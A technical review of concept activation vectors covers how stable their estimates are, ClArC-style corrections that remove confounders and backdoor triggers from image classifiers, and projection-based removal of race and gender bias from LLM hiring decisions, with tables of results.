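The difference of means followed the 1/N rule closely, but the support vector machine's variability fell by only about 37% over this range, even with thirty times as many random examples. For applications that need a stable direction, such as removing a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the computing budget allows.

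TCAV scores often remained unstable even when the direction had settled, because they count signs, and the sign keeps changing for images with a sensitivity near zero. For these scores, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the examples for one direction and replacing the count of signs with a smooth function. In their model, this can match the average result of the divided runs with about a third less variance for a neutral concept.

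The theorem holds the concept examples fixed, a limitation that matters more for confounders. As N grows, the direction converges to a limit that still depends on which concept examples the researcher had. In the running example, the concept examples would be the 8 purple slides, so the theorem describes only the 2% of the error variance that comes from the pink slides. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random and find that the covariance of a difference of means falls only to Σ₁/n₁, even with unlimited non-concept examples.

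Wenkmann and Garreau also tested different numbers of concept examples. In all four kinds of data, the directions generally became more stable as this number grew. They caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### Other measurements of stability

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied directions that steer a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. The study used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of positive and negative examples aligned more closely with the resulting direction. This alignment corresponds to *a* in the formula for controlled pairs, where a higher value also means that the direction stabilises with fewer examples.

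The choice of method affects stability too. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the vector from the mean of all examples to the mean of the concept examples, which has the same direction as a pattern CAV. With 60 pictures per concept, its repeated estimates were more alike than those from a support vector machine. Pahde and colleagues report that filter CAVs are sensitive to the regularisation strength and the random seed, particularly when data are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the seed had almost no effect in a small network for tabular data, so sensitivity to it may depend on the setting. They also found that stronger regularisation made the directions more stable.

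### What resampling can and cannot detect

One way to check for random error is to recompute the direction from different examples and measure how well the results agree. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of ρ with the direction that unlimited examples would give, their cosine with each other is about ρ². Low agreement therefore indicates random error, but the amount of agreement depends on which examples change. The table uses 8 purple and 392 pink slides, for which the cosine with the true direction is 0.44.

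| What changes between two estimates | Expected cosine between them |
|---|---|
| Only the pink slides | 0.98 |
| Both sets, redrawn with replacement from the same slides | 0.59 |
| Both sets, with entirely new slides | 0.20 |

Changing only the pink slides makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because they all share the chance peculiarities of the same eight purple slides. The usual practice of repeating a concept test with fresh random pictures has this weakness if the concept pictures stay the same. The bootstrap redraws both sets with replacement, so it varies the purple slides too, but its results still differ too little because they all come from the same eight purple slides.

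For a pattern CAV, a direct calculation avoids this problem. Let T₁ and T₀ be the total variances within the two sets (the sums of the variances of all components), and let h be the estimate before normalisation. Then

ρ ≈ √(1 − (T₁/n₁ + T₀/n₀)/‖h‖²)

In the example, the expected values give √(1 − 65.3/81.3) = 0.44, the correct answer. A real sample of eight would give a less exact result, but it could still show that the direction is unreliable.

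Neither resampling nor this formula can reveal a bias that affects every sample. If purple slides contain more cancer than pink ones, estimates from such slides vary around v + Δu instead of v, so they can agree closely with each other and still be biased. The table shows this for the running example with both classes pooled, assuming that cancer and the colour cast shift the activations equally far in orthogonal directions.

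| | Both classes (400 purple, 400 pink) | Healthy slides only (8 purple, 392 pink) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between independent estimates | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Cosine with the colour cast | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Typical cosine with cancer | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Evidence of cancer removed by projection | 44% | Less than 0.2% |

The pooled estimate is more reproducible and closer to the true direction, but it would remove almost half of the evidence of cancer. The estimate from healthy slides would leave almost all of that evidence, but also most of the colour cast. A researcher who chose between the two directions by their stability would therefore pick the pooled estimate, which is the more harmful of the two.

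Schnoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of birds. They computed pattern CAVs for ten attributes from 40, 160 or 400 examples, redrawing the examples 250 times for each setting. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a direction computed from the pooled pictures can partly represent species. As a less biased reference, they calculated the difference between pictures with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. As the number of examples N grew, the variance of the pooled directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, but their gap from the reference remained. For some of the smoothed scores, the error relative to the reference rose slightly with more examples, because the added examples reduced the uncertainty around a biased direction.

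Adjusting for correlated features can reduce such a bias, but it may require many more examples. In the simulations by Rane and colleagues, one alternative to ICON attributed to each concept only the variance that no other concept could explain. In the last hidden layer, this method needed about 5,000 annotated images to match the accuracy ICON reached with about 250.

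## Corrections built on the estimated direction

A correction inherits the errors of the direction it uses, and their effect depends on the method. The four methods in the ClArC family all act on the activations z of one chosen layer. P-ClArC moves every image to the same coordinate along the estimated direction. A-ClArC does the same with a different coordinate and then retrains the later layers. RR-ClArC retrains the later layers with a penalty on their sensitivity to the direction, and R-ClArC projects only some of the images. In the formulas below, d is the estimated direction, scaled to length 1.

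### P-ClArC: projection with an anchor

Ordinary projection sets the coordinate along d to zero, which may be a value that no real image has. Anders and colleagues instead move every image to the average coordinate of the clean examples:

z′ = z − [d · (z − z₀)]d

The anchor z₀ is the mean activation of the clean examples. Ordinary projection would move the purple slide at (3, 2) in the toy latent space to (3, 0). If pink slides had an average coordinate of 0.5 along the colour direction, P-ClArC would instead move the purple slide to (3, 0.5), a colour value the head normally receives for pink slides.

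If the head is linear, with weights w and constant b, the correction amounts to replacing them with

w′ = w − (w · d)d and b′ = b + (w · d)(d · z₀)

The anchor appears only in the constant, so it adds the same amount to every image's score. It can change which images pass the threshold but not how they rank. If several layers follow the projection, the anchor also keeps the activations in a range those layers can handle.

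P-ClArC requires no retraining, but whether it works without retraining depends on where the confounder occurs. With an accurate direction, an image receives the score it would have had without the confounder. In the illustration by Anders and colleagues, only one class contained the confounder, and the network already classified clean images of both classes correctly. The network in the running example misclassifies clean images of cancer, which are the pink ones. Suppose its score is c + 2q, where c is 1 for cancer and q is 1 for a purple slide, and it answers "cancer" above 1.5. Removing the colour term leaves c, which is never above 1.5, so the network now misses the purple cancers too, even with a perfect direction.

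One remedy is to fine-tune the layers after the projection. Delzer and Bender point out that whether this is needed depends on how the confounder is distributed over the classes. Another remedy is to move the anchor. Anders and colleagues mention using the mean of all examples, with and without the confounder, which in this case adds 1 to every score. Healthy slides then score 1 and cancers 2, so all four groups are on the correct side of the threshold.

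For several confounders at once, Bareeva and colleagues put the directions into the columns of a matrix V and compute

z′ = z − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(z − z₀)

with z₀ now the mean of examples that have none of the confounders. This is the smallest change to z that gives it the anchor's coordinate along every direction. The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ prevents the formula from subtracting the shared part of two overlapping directions twice.

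### A-ClArC: adding the confounder to every image

A-ClArC uses the same formula as P-ClArC but replaces z₀ with the mean activation of the examples that have the confounder, so every image appears to contain the confounder. Without further training, the network would assign almost all images to the class it associates with the confounder. Fine-tuning the later layers on these altered activations trains them to separate the classes by other features, since the coordinate along d is now the same for every image.

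This pressure is indirect. When all images have the same coordinate along d, training adjusts a linear head's weight along d and its constant b in a fixed proportion. Training can stop when their combined effect is right, even if the weight along d is not zero. The remaining weight lets the confounder influence the output again once the network receives unaltered images. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) gives this indirectness as a reason why A-ClArC may unlearn a confounder only partially.

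### RR-ClArC: a penalty on the gradient

Dreyer and colleagues proposed RR-ClArC (for Right Reason) to address the sensitivity itself. They fine-tune the network with the loss

L = L_class + λ(∇[m · h(z)] · d)²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, h(z) is the list of class scores, m assigns a weight to each class, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if a small step along d leaves the weighted sum of the scores unchanged. The layers up to and including the chosen one have to stay frozen, or the confounder's direction could move away from d.

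Setting the vector m to 1 for one class and 0 for all others corrects only that class, because only its score has to become insensitive to d. Setting m to 1 everywhere covers all classes, but if a step along d raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the changes cancel and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by drawing each entry of m at random from −1 and 1 for every image. The cross terms then average to zero, so the expected penalty is the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the classes.

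They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They added timestamps to half of the training pictures of tench, a type of fish, so that the network learned to associate timestamps with tench. Digital clocks look somewhat like timestamps, and both P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the "digital clock" class and similar classes. RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when applied only to the "tench" class, but did about as much damage as the other two methods when applied to all classes.

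The extra gradient increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20%. More fundamentally, the penalty controls the response to a small step, whereas a real watermark shifts the activations by a large one. For a linear head, controlling the first response also controls the second, but a network with several layers after the cut can barely respond to small steps around the training images and still respond to the full shift.

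### R-ClArC: projection under a condition

Bareeva and colleagues started from a problem similar to that of the timestamp and the clock. A network that recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over needs a correction for hurdles, but hurdles resemble stripes, which it needs for zebras. Their method, R-ClArC (for Reactive), first checks each image and applies the projection only if a condition holds:

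- The *class condition* holds if the network predicts a class associated with the confounder.
- The *artifact condition* holds if a linear classifier detects the confounder in the activations.
- The combined condition requires both.

Checking the artifact condition is a detection task, and a filter is the better choice for detection. Bareeva and colleagues therefore used a support vector machine to detect each confounder and a pattern CAV to remove it. The detectors were 88.6% to 100% accurate on held-out examples.

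If the direction is accurate and orthogonal to everything else, P-ClArC hardly changes clean images, so restricting it to images with the artifact adds nothing. The restriction is meant to limit the damage when the direction is inaccurate or overlaps with other features. It can't help with clean images that the network already gets wrong, such as the pink cancers, because those images are not corrected.

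| Method | What it does | Retraining | Can act on single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Moves all images to the clean examples' coordinate | Optional | No |
| A-ClArC | Moves all images to the confounded examples' coordinate | Required | No |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity along the direction | Required | Yes, through m |
| R-ClArC | Projects only if a condition holds | Not required, apart from any detector | Yes, through the predicted class |

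### What a tilted direction does

Let v and u now be the true directions of the confounder and the causal feature, orthogonal and both of length 1. An image's activations in the plane they span are qv + cu. Suppose the estimate tilts towards the causal feature by an angle θ:

d = v cos θ + u sin θ

Projection removes everything along d and leaves only the perpendicular direction in the plane, u cos θ − v sin θ. The image's coordinate along that direction is

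c cos θ − q sin θ

A fraction cos θ of the causal signal remains, along with a fraction sin θ of the confounder. The two lie on the same line with opposite signs, so a small decrease in the cancer signal and a small increase in the purple signal can produce the same input to the later layers.

In the pooled running example, the correlation in the examples gives tan θ = 0.96, so this coordinate is 0.72 × (c − 0.96q). The expression in brackets is 0 for A−, −0.96 for A+, 1 for B− and 0.04 for B+. The two majority groups, healthy pink slides (A−) and purple cancers (B+), therefore have nearly the same value, while the two minority groups are at opposite ends.

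Without retraining, a head can even rank slides along this line in reverse order. The table uses a head that scores each slide as c + 2q, with a threshold of 1.5 for "cancer", and anchors both projections at the mean of all slides.

| Group | Correct answer | Score before | Score with the true direction | Score with the pooled direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | Healthy | 0 | 1 | 1.51 |
| A+ | Healthy | 2 | 1 | 1.97 |
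| B− | Cancer | 1 | 2 | 1.03 |
| B+ | Cancer | 3 | 2 | 1.49 |

Before the correction, the network classifies the majority groups correctly and the minority groups incorrectly. Correcting with the true direction makes it classify both minority groups correctly. Correcting with the pooled direction makes it misclassify all four groups, the majority groups narrowly and the minority groups by a wide margin.

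The head's sensitivity to the remaining line is w_u cos θ − w_v sin θ, where θ is the tilt and w_u and w_v are the head's weights for the causal feature and the confounder. This is negative if w_v is more than cos θ/sin θ times as large as w_u. That threshold is 5.7 at a tilt of 10 degrees, 1.6 at 32 degrees and 1.04 at 44 degrees. The sensitivity therefore turns negative at the smallest tilt in the networks that rely most on the confounder, which are the ones that most need correcting.

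If the estimated direction tilts away from the causal feature, sin θ is negative, and the correction leaves part of the confounder in place but cannot flip its sign.

Fine-tuning can correct the sign, but it can't recover the information lost in the projection. If each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the original plane separates healthy pink slides from purple cancers almost perfectly, but after the projection the AUC for telling them apart is 0.58. Since these two groups make up 98% of the training images, fine-tuning strongly favors any feature in the remaining dimensions that distinguishes them. That feature could be another sign of cancer or, just as easily, another trace of the hospital.

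RR-ClArC leads to the same line through its penalty. With a linear head and a very strong penalty, the weights must satisfy w · d = 0, so w_v = −w_u tan θ. In the pooled example, a purple cast would lower the corrected network's cancer score almost as strongly as cancerous tissue would raise it. A weaker penalty would leave the head between this state and its original reliance on colour.

With a perfect detector, R-ClArC leaves the pink slides unchanged but still applies the tilted projection to the purple ones. With the head from the table and the mean of the pink slides as the anchor, it wrongly scores healthy purple slides (0.49) above purple cancers (0.01).

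### Collapses on clean images

Bareeva and colleagues measured how much correction reduces accuracy on clean images in three networks trained on the skin lesions of ISIC2019. They corrected for band-aids, pen marks and reflections together, after the last convolutional layer. They used the pattern CAVs from controlled pairs. Controlled pairs remove most of the error from unbalanced examples but not the overlap within the network. The table shows the accuracy on clean images.

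| Network | Before | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class condition | R-ClArC, artifact condition | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

P-ClArC cost between 16 and 34 percentage points, and R-ClArC under both conditions less than one.

The losses were larger on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. In the version with ten classes and ten background objects, suppressing all ten objects reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Random guessing would score about 10%. R-ClArC under both conditions kept the first two networks at their original accuracy and the third at 83.4%.

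The F1 scores that Bareeva and colleagues report alongside these accuracies reveal how the networks failed. The F1 score combines the precision and recall for a class, and here it is evidently an average over the classes. A network that gives every image the same answer has an average F1 score of

2p / [K(1 + p)]

where p is its accuracy and K the number of classes. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions, p = 0.515 and K = 8 give 8.5%, exactly the reported value. The formula also matches for two of the three networks with ten background objects, and for two of the three in the backdoor experiment with the green box. In five of nine cases, then, P-ClArC seems to have pushed every clean image into a single class. This is what one would expect if the projection removed the differences between the classes, or shifted all the images across a decision boundary.

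### Backdoors that survived

In the backdoor experiment, the green box makes the model classify birds of class 0 as class 1. A successful correction should therefore raise accuracy on images with the box without lowering it on the others.

| Network | Method | Clean images | Images with the green box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| ResNet18 | P-ClArC | 40.1% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | R-ClArC, both conditions | 97.6% | 97.0% |
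| VGG16 | None | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| VGG16 | P-ClArC | 59.9% | 0% |
| VGG16 | R-ClArC, both conditions | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | R-ClArC, both conditions | 99.4% | 6.1% |

P-ClArC reached 100% in ResNet18 only because the network classified every bird as class 0, so this result does not count as a success. R-ClArC did succeed in this network, recovering nearly all the images with the box and losing only about one point on the others. The artifact condition was essential. With the class condition alone, accuracy on clean images stayed at 40.1%, because correctly predicting class 1 for a clean image triggered the harmful projection.

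In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC did not change accuracy on clean images or on images with the box, so the backdoor still worked fully. The projection apparently left images already predicted as class 1 in that class, so applying it only to those images changed no predictions. In VGG16, using the artifact condition alone reduced accuracy on images with the box to 3.0%.

These failures are hard to attribute to a poor estimate of the direction. The average cosine similarity between the direction and the individual shifts was 0.78 in VGG16 and 0.86 in EfficientNet-B0, similar to the 0.82 in ResNet18, where the correction worked. However, a shift with a similarity of 0.86 still keeps 51% of its length after projection, which may be enough to trigger a backdoor. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a single direction may not be sufficient.

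Bareeva and colleagues also measured how much of the network's *relevance*, a score that heat maps distribute over the pixels, fell on the box. R-ClArC reduced this share from 22.7% to 11.3% in VGG16 and from 37.0% to 24.9% in EfficientNet-B0, but the networks still gave the wrong answer just as often. R-ClArC would have looked more effective if judged by heat maps alone.

R-ClArC can also make predictions worse on the images it does correct. With the ten background objects, EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified 97.0% of the images that contained them, all from class 0. R-ClArC under both conditions reduced this to 1.5%. Accuracy could reasonably fall somewhat, since the model had been using the objects to identify the class, but 1.5% is well below guessing, so the projection must have removed or reversed evidence about the bird itself.

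A similar trade-off appeared on the skin lesions. Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test image and measured accuracy again:

| Network | Before | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class condition | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

The combined condition, which had preserved ResNet18's accuracy on clean images well, barely helped on images with pasted reflections. The share of relevance on the reflection fell only from 23.9% to 21.9%, which suggests that the correction was rarely applied. The reflection detector for this network had been 98.4% accurate on held-out examples, so it may have recognised real reflections better than pasted ones. In VGG16, correcting every image worked better than correcting only some, because every image in this test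 had the confounder.

### Fine-tuning instead of projecting

Dreyer and colleagues compared the three older methods on four datasets, each with three networks. For ISIC2019, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of images from one class, a change that is barely visible. They fine-tuned every network for ten epochs (passes through the training data), including those to which they later applied P-ClArC. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on clean images and the second is accuracy when every test image contains the message.

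| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.2% / 34.9% | 81.8% / 56.8% | 84.2% / 62.9% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1% / 49.0% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% |
| A-ClArC | 75.2% / 49.5% | 77.1% / 65.0% | 77.7% / 72.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3% / 57.0% | 78.5% / 71.2% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the confounder in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, tying once with P-ClArC. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 5.5 points. The effect of P-ClArC varied much more between networks. It was almost harmless in some but lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 by more than 64 points. The fine-tuning before P-ClArC could not prevent this, because the later layers had adapted to activations that still contained the direction. RR-ClArC lets these layers adapt while it suppresses their sensitivity to the direction, so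 they can use other features to make up for the lost evidence.

RR-ClArC still depends on the choice of CAV. Pahde and colleagues applied it with pattern CAVs and four kinds of filter. The table shows their results for the timestamped version of ISIC2019. The last three columns give accuracy when every test image has the timestamp.

| Network | Clean images, before → after (pattern) | Timestamp, before | Timestamp, best filter | Timestamp, pattern |
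|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82% → 80% | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | 84% → 76% | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87% → 86% | 55% | 55% | 61% |

Patterns were far more effective than filters in VGG16 and clearly better in the other two networks. But although they gained 19 points in ResNet18, they also lost 8 points on clean images. Filters from logistic regression and the support vector machine lost only 1 and 2 points on clean images in that network with the same penalty weight, λ = 5 × 10⁹, the highest that Pahde and colleagues tried. A direction that contains more of the timestamp can also contain more of what accompanies it, and a strong penalty then suppresses both. These results cannot show whether the useful evidence entered through the estimate or already overlapped with the timestamp in the network.

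Results were more mixed on the X-rays of children's hands, where brightness was the confounder. On brightened images, the pattern raised VGG16's accuracy from 50% to 75%, compared with 70% for the best filter. But in ResNet18, logistic regression reached 74% and the pattern only 67%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the artifact's direction. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern raised accuracy by 15 points on brightened images and lowered it by 5 on clean ones.

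The benefit was also smaller for band-aids, a confounder already present in the photographs. ResNet18's accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid was 79% before and after correction, regardless of which CAV was used. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting with the pattern CAV lowered accuracy by 3 points, both on images with band-aids and on images without them. Neither network had relied much on band-aids, so correction had little to improve.

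### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the same kind of projection to language models that decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models the same résumés with names that suggested different races or genders. Instructions not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests, but adding details such as the company's name and culture produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

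For each attribute, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. They used short decision scenarios in which race and gender varied independently of the other details, so the causal features should be balanced between the sets. They divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. The correction, called *affine concept editing*, is then

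z′ = z − Σ (z · dᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ

where the sum runs over the directions for race and gender, and bᵢ is the midpoint between the two groups' average coordinates. This is P-ClArC with a different anchor, which makes sense because neither group is "clean". Karvonen and Marks applied it in every layer and to every token (a word or part of a word), without retraining. Unlike the formula with (VᵀV)⁻¹, a simple sum moves both coordinates exactly to their midpoints only if the two directions are orthogonal.

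In tests on four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3), the correction reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college or a predominantly white one. The directions came from scenarios that stated or implied race in other ways, so they evidently captured something more general than a set of names.

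The side effects varied between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the four models scored between 73% and 80% before the correction. The correction lowered Mistral's score by 0.10 percentage points, Gemma-2's by 0.48, the larger Gemma-3 model's by 1.11 and the smaller one's by 3.71.

The anchor was essential for some models. In preliminary tests, setting the coordinates to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is related to Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations. If both groups' coordinates are far from zero, setting them to zero changes the activations much more than removing the difference between the groups does.

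Dividing by the standard deviations also reduced the loss on MMLU for Gemma-3, but it can leave much of the difference between the groups in place. Suppose the two groups differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10. The scaled direction is then close to (1, 0.1), and projecting it out leaves a difference of (−0.09, 0.89). The correction changes the second component only a little, where a larger change might do more harm, so most of the difference in that component remains. Corrections in later layers may remove some of it, which could help explain why the final decisions showed so little bias.

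In settings without bias, the correction changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. This suggests that it did not shift the decision threshold much, as a badly chosen anchor would, but it is weaker evidence that the correction preserved information about qualifications. A model that lost some of that information could accept the same number of candidates but choose worse ones. Detecting this would require résumés whose correct ranking is known, just as Bareeva and colleagues needed labelled clean images to discover the damage from P-ClArC.

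## A test of the corrections with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC in conditions that make a confounder's direction hard to estimate. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one confounder. The proportions in the running example also come from their study.

| Dataset | Class A / class B | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark / bright square | Brightness of the background |
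| CelebA Smiling | Not smiling / smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Not blond / blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue / metastases | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Primordial / growing | Size |

The Squares images are computer-generated and, apart from mild noise, differ only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background and the square's position. The pink and purple tissue slides come from Camelyon17.

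Every dataset except Follicles has a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric version with one. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, of which each minority group contributes 8 and 2. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, so its smallest group has 93 training images. Its test set has only about 150 images, while the other test sets have between 1,600 and 20,260.

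Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 on each version, starting from random weights, and applied every correction to that network. For P-ClArC, they tried 13 positions for the projection, from the input image to the last pooling layer, and varied the class that supplied the examples, the type of CAV (pattern or support vector machine) and the pooling. For RR-ClArC, they also varied the strength and form of the penalty. Both methods included fine-tuning the later layers. Delzer and Bender selected the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

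### Three methods without a concept direction

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains a network to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves no badly fitted group to improve. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) therefore combined the method with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

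*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the final layer, using a small set of images in which class and confounder are unrelated. Kirichenko (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, arguing that ordinary training learns the causal features but gives them too little weight. DFR works best with images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender had no unseen images to spare, so they used 32 training images, eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. Retraining only the final layer may also not be enough, because networks can discard important attributes before they reach it, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*.

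*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates new training images. A generative model alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the causal feature has changed too. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) illustrates this with follicles. If a growing follicle loses its extra cells, it has become a primordial one. If only its size changes, it is still a growing follicle, and CFKD adds the new image to the training set with its original label. Many of the added images resemble the minority groups.

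CFKD needs no confounder labels, but its teacher in this study was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD depends heavily on its image generator. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests three alternative generators on the symmetric tissue slides. None raised accuracy above the uncorrected 55.3%, while the usual generator raised it to 78.7%.

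### Results with correct confounder labels

The table shows the average group accuracy on test images, in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
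| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. P-ClArC improved every network, though by less than two points on CelebA Blond. RR-ClArC usually did better than P-ClArC but failed on the asymmetric tissue slides.

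In some cases, worst-group accuracy changed more than average accuracy. On the symmetric tissue slides, it rose from 9.2% to 62.6% with P-ClArC and 68.7% with RR-ClArC, compared with 45.9% for CFKD. On symmetric CelebA Blond, RR-ClArC raised it from 38.2% to 55.8%, although average accuracy hardly changed.

Bender and colleagues had already published most of the symmetric scores, so these results are not an independent replication. The two papers differ most on DFR, which scored 71.9% on the symmetric tissue slides in the earlier paper and 63.2% in the later one. On Follicles, DFR scored higher in the later paper (82.7%, up from 73.3%), as did the uncorrected network.

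### Finding confounder labels with heat maps

All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the confounder. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced SpRAy to summarise the strategies behind a classifier's decisions. It has four main steps:

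1. Compute a heat map for each image.
2. Shrink the heat maps to a common size.
3. Link each heat map to the most similar ones, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to give each image a few coordinates.
4. Look for clusters in these coordinates, which a person then inspects.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to group heat maps for photographs of horses, they found one cluster based on horses and riders, one on hurdles and two on a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. In Delzer and Bender's data, a minority group makes up only 2% of its class, so SpRAy has far fewer similar heat maps to group.

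Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could have obtained the same labels. Even with that knowledge, they found no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions: both versions of CelebA Blond, the asymmetric CelebA Smiling and the symmetric tissue slides. The tissue slides clustered according to a black bar that covered part of some images, and the CelebA Blond portraits often clustered according to background colour.

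In the next table, label accuracy is the share of images in each SpRAy group whose confounder label is correct. The other columns show average group accuracy with correct labels and with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | Label accuracy in A−, A+, B−, B+ (%) | P-ClArC, correct → SpRAy | RR-ClArC, correct → SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100, 100, 81.8, 99.8 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
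| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2, 98.4, 99.8, 100 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1, 20.0, 58.3, 99.4 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3, 64.5, 99.8, 81.8 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 87.3, 76.1, 63.4, 96.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

The 20% in CelebA Smiling means that SpRAy labeled 30 people who were not smiling as having an opaque watermark, and only 6 of them had one. If such errors were unrelated to everything else in the pictures, the watermark's contribution to a difference of means within that class would shrink to 19% of its true length. Yet P-ClArC lost only about one point, possibly because the search took its examples from the other class, where the labels were better.

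The Squares results suggest how much the scores vary for other reasons. SpRAy mislabelled only 3 of the 1,000 symmetric images and 7 of the 1,000 asymmetric ones, yet RR-ClArC gained 7 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 9 on the asymmetric one. Small differences in the tables, such as 78.6% against 79.6%, therefore mean very little.

### The case against the eight examples

Delzer and Bender suspect that the eight images in a minority group limited P-ClArC. If those images are unrepresentative, the CAV may miss the confounder's true direction or become entangled with causal features. This is consistent with the earlier 512-dimensional calculation, in which the expected random error put the estimate 64 degrees from the true direction.

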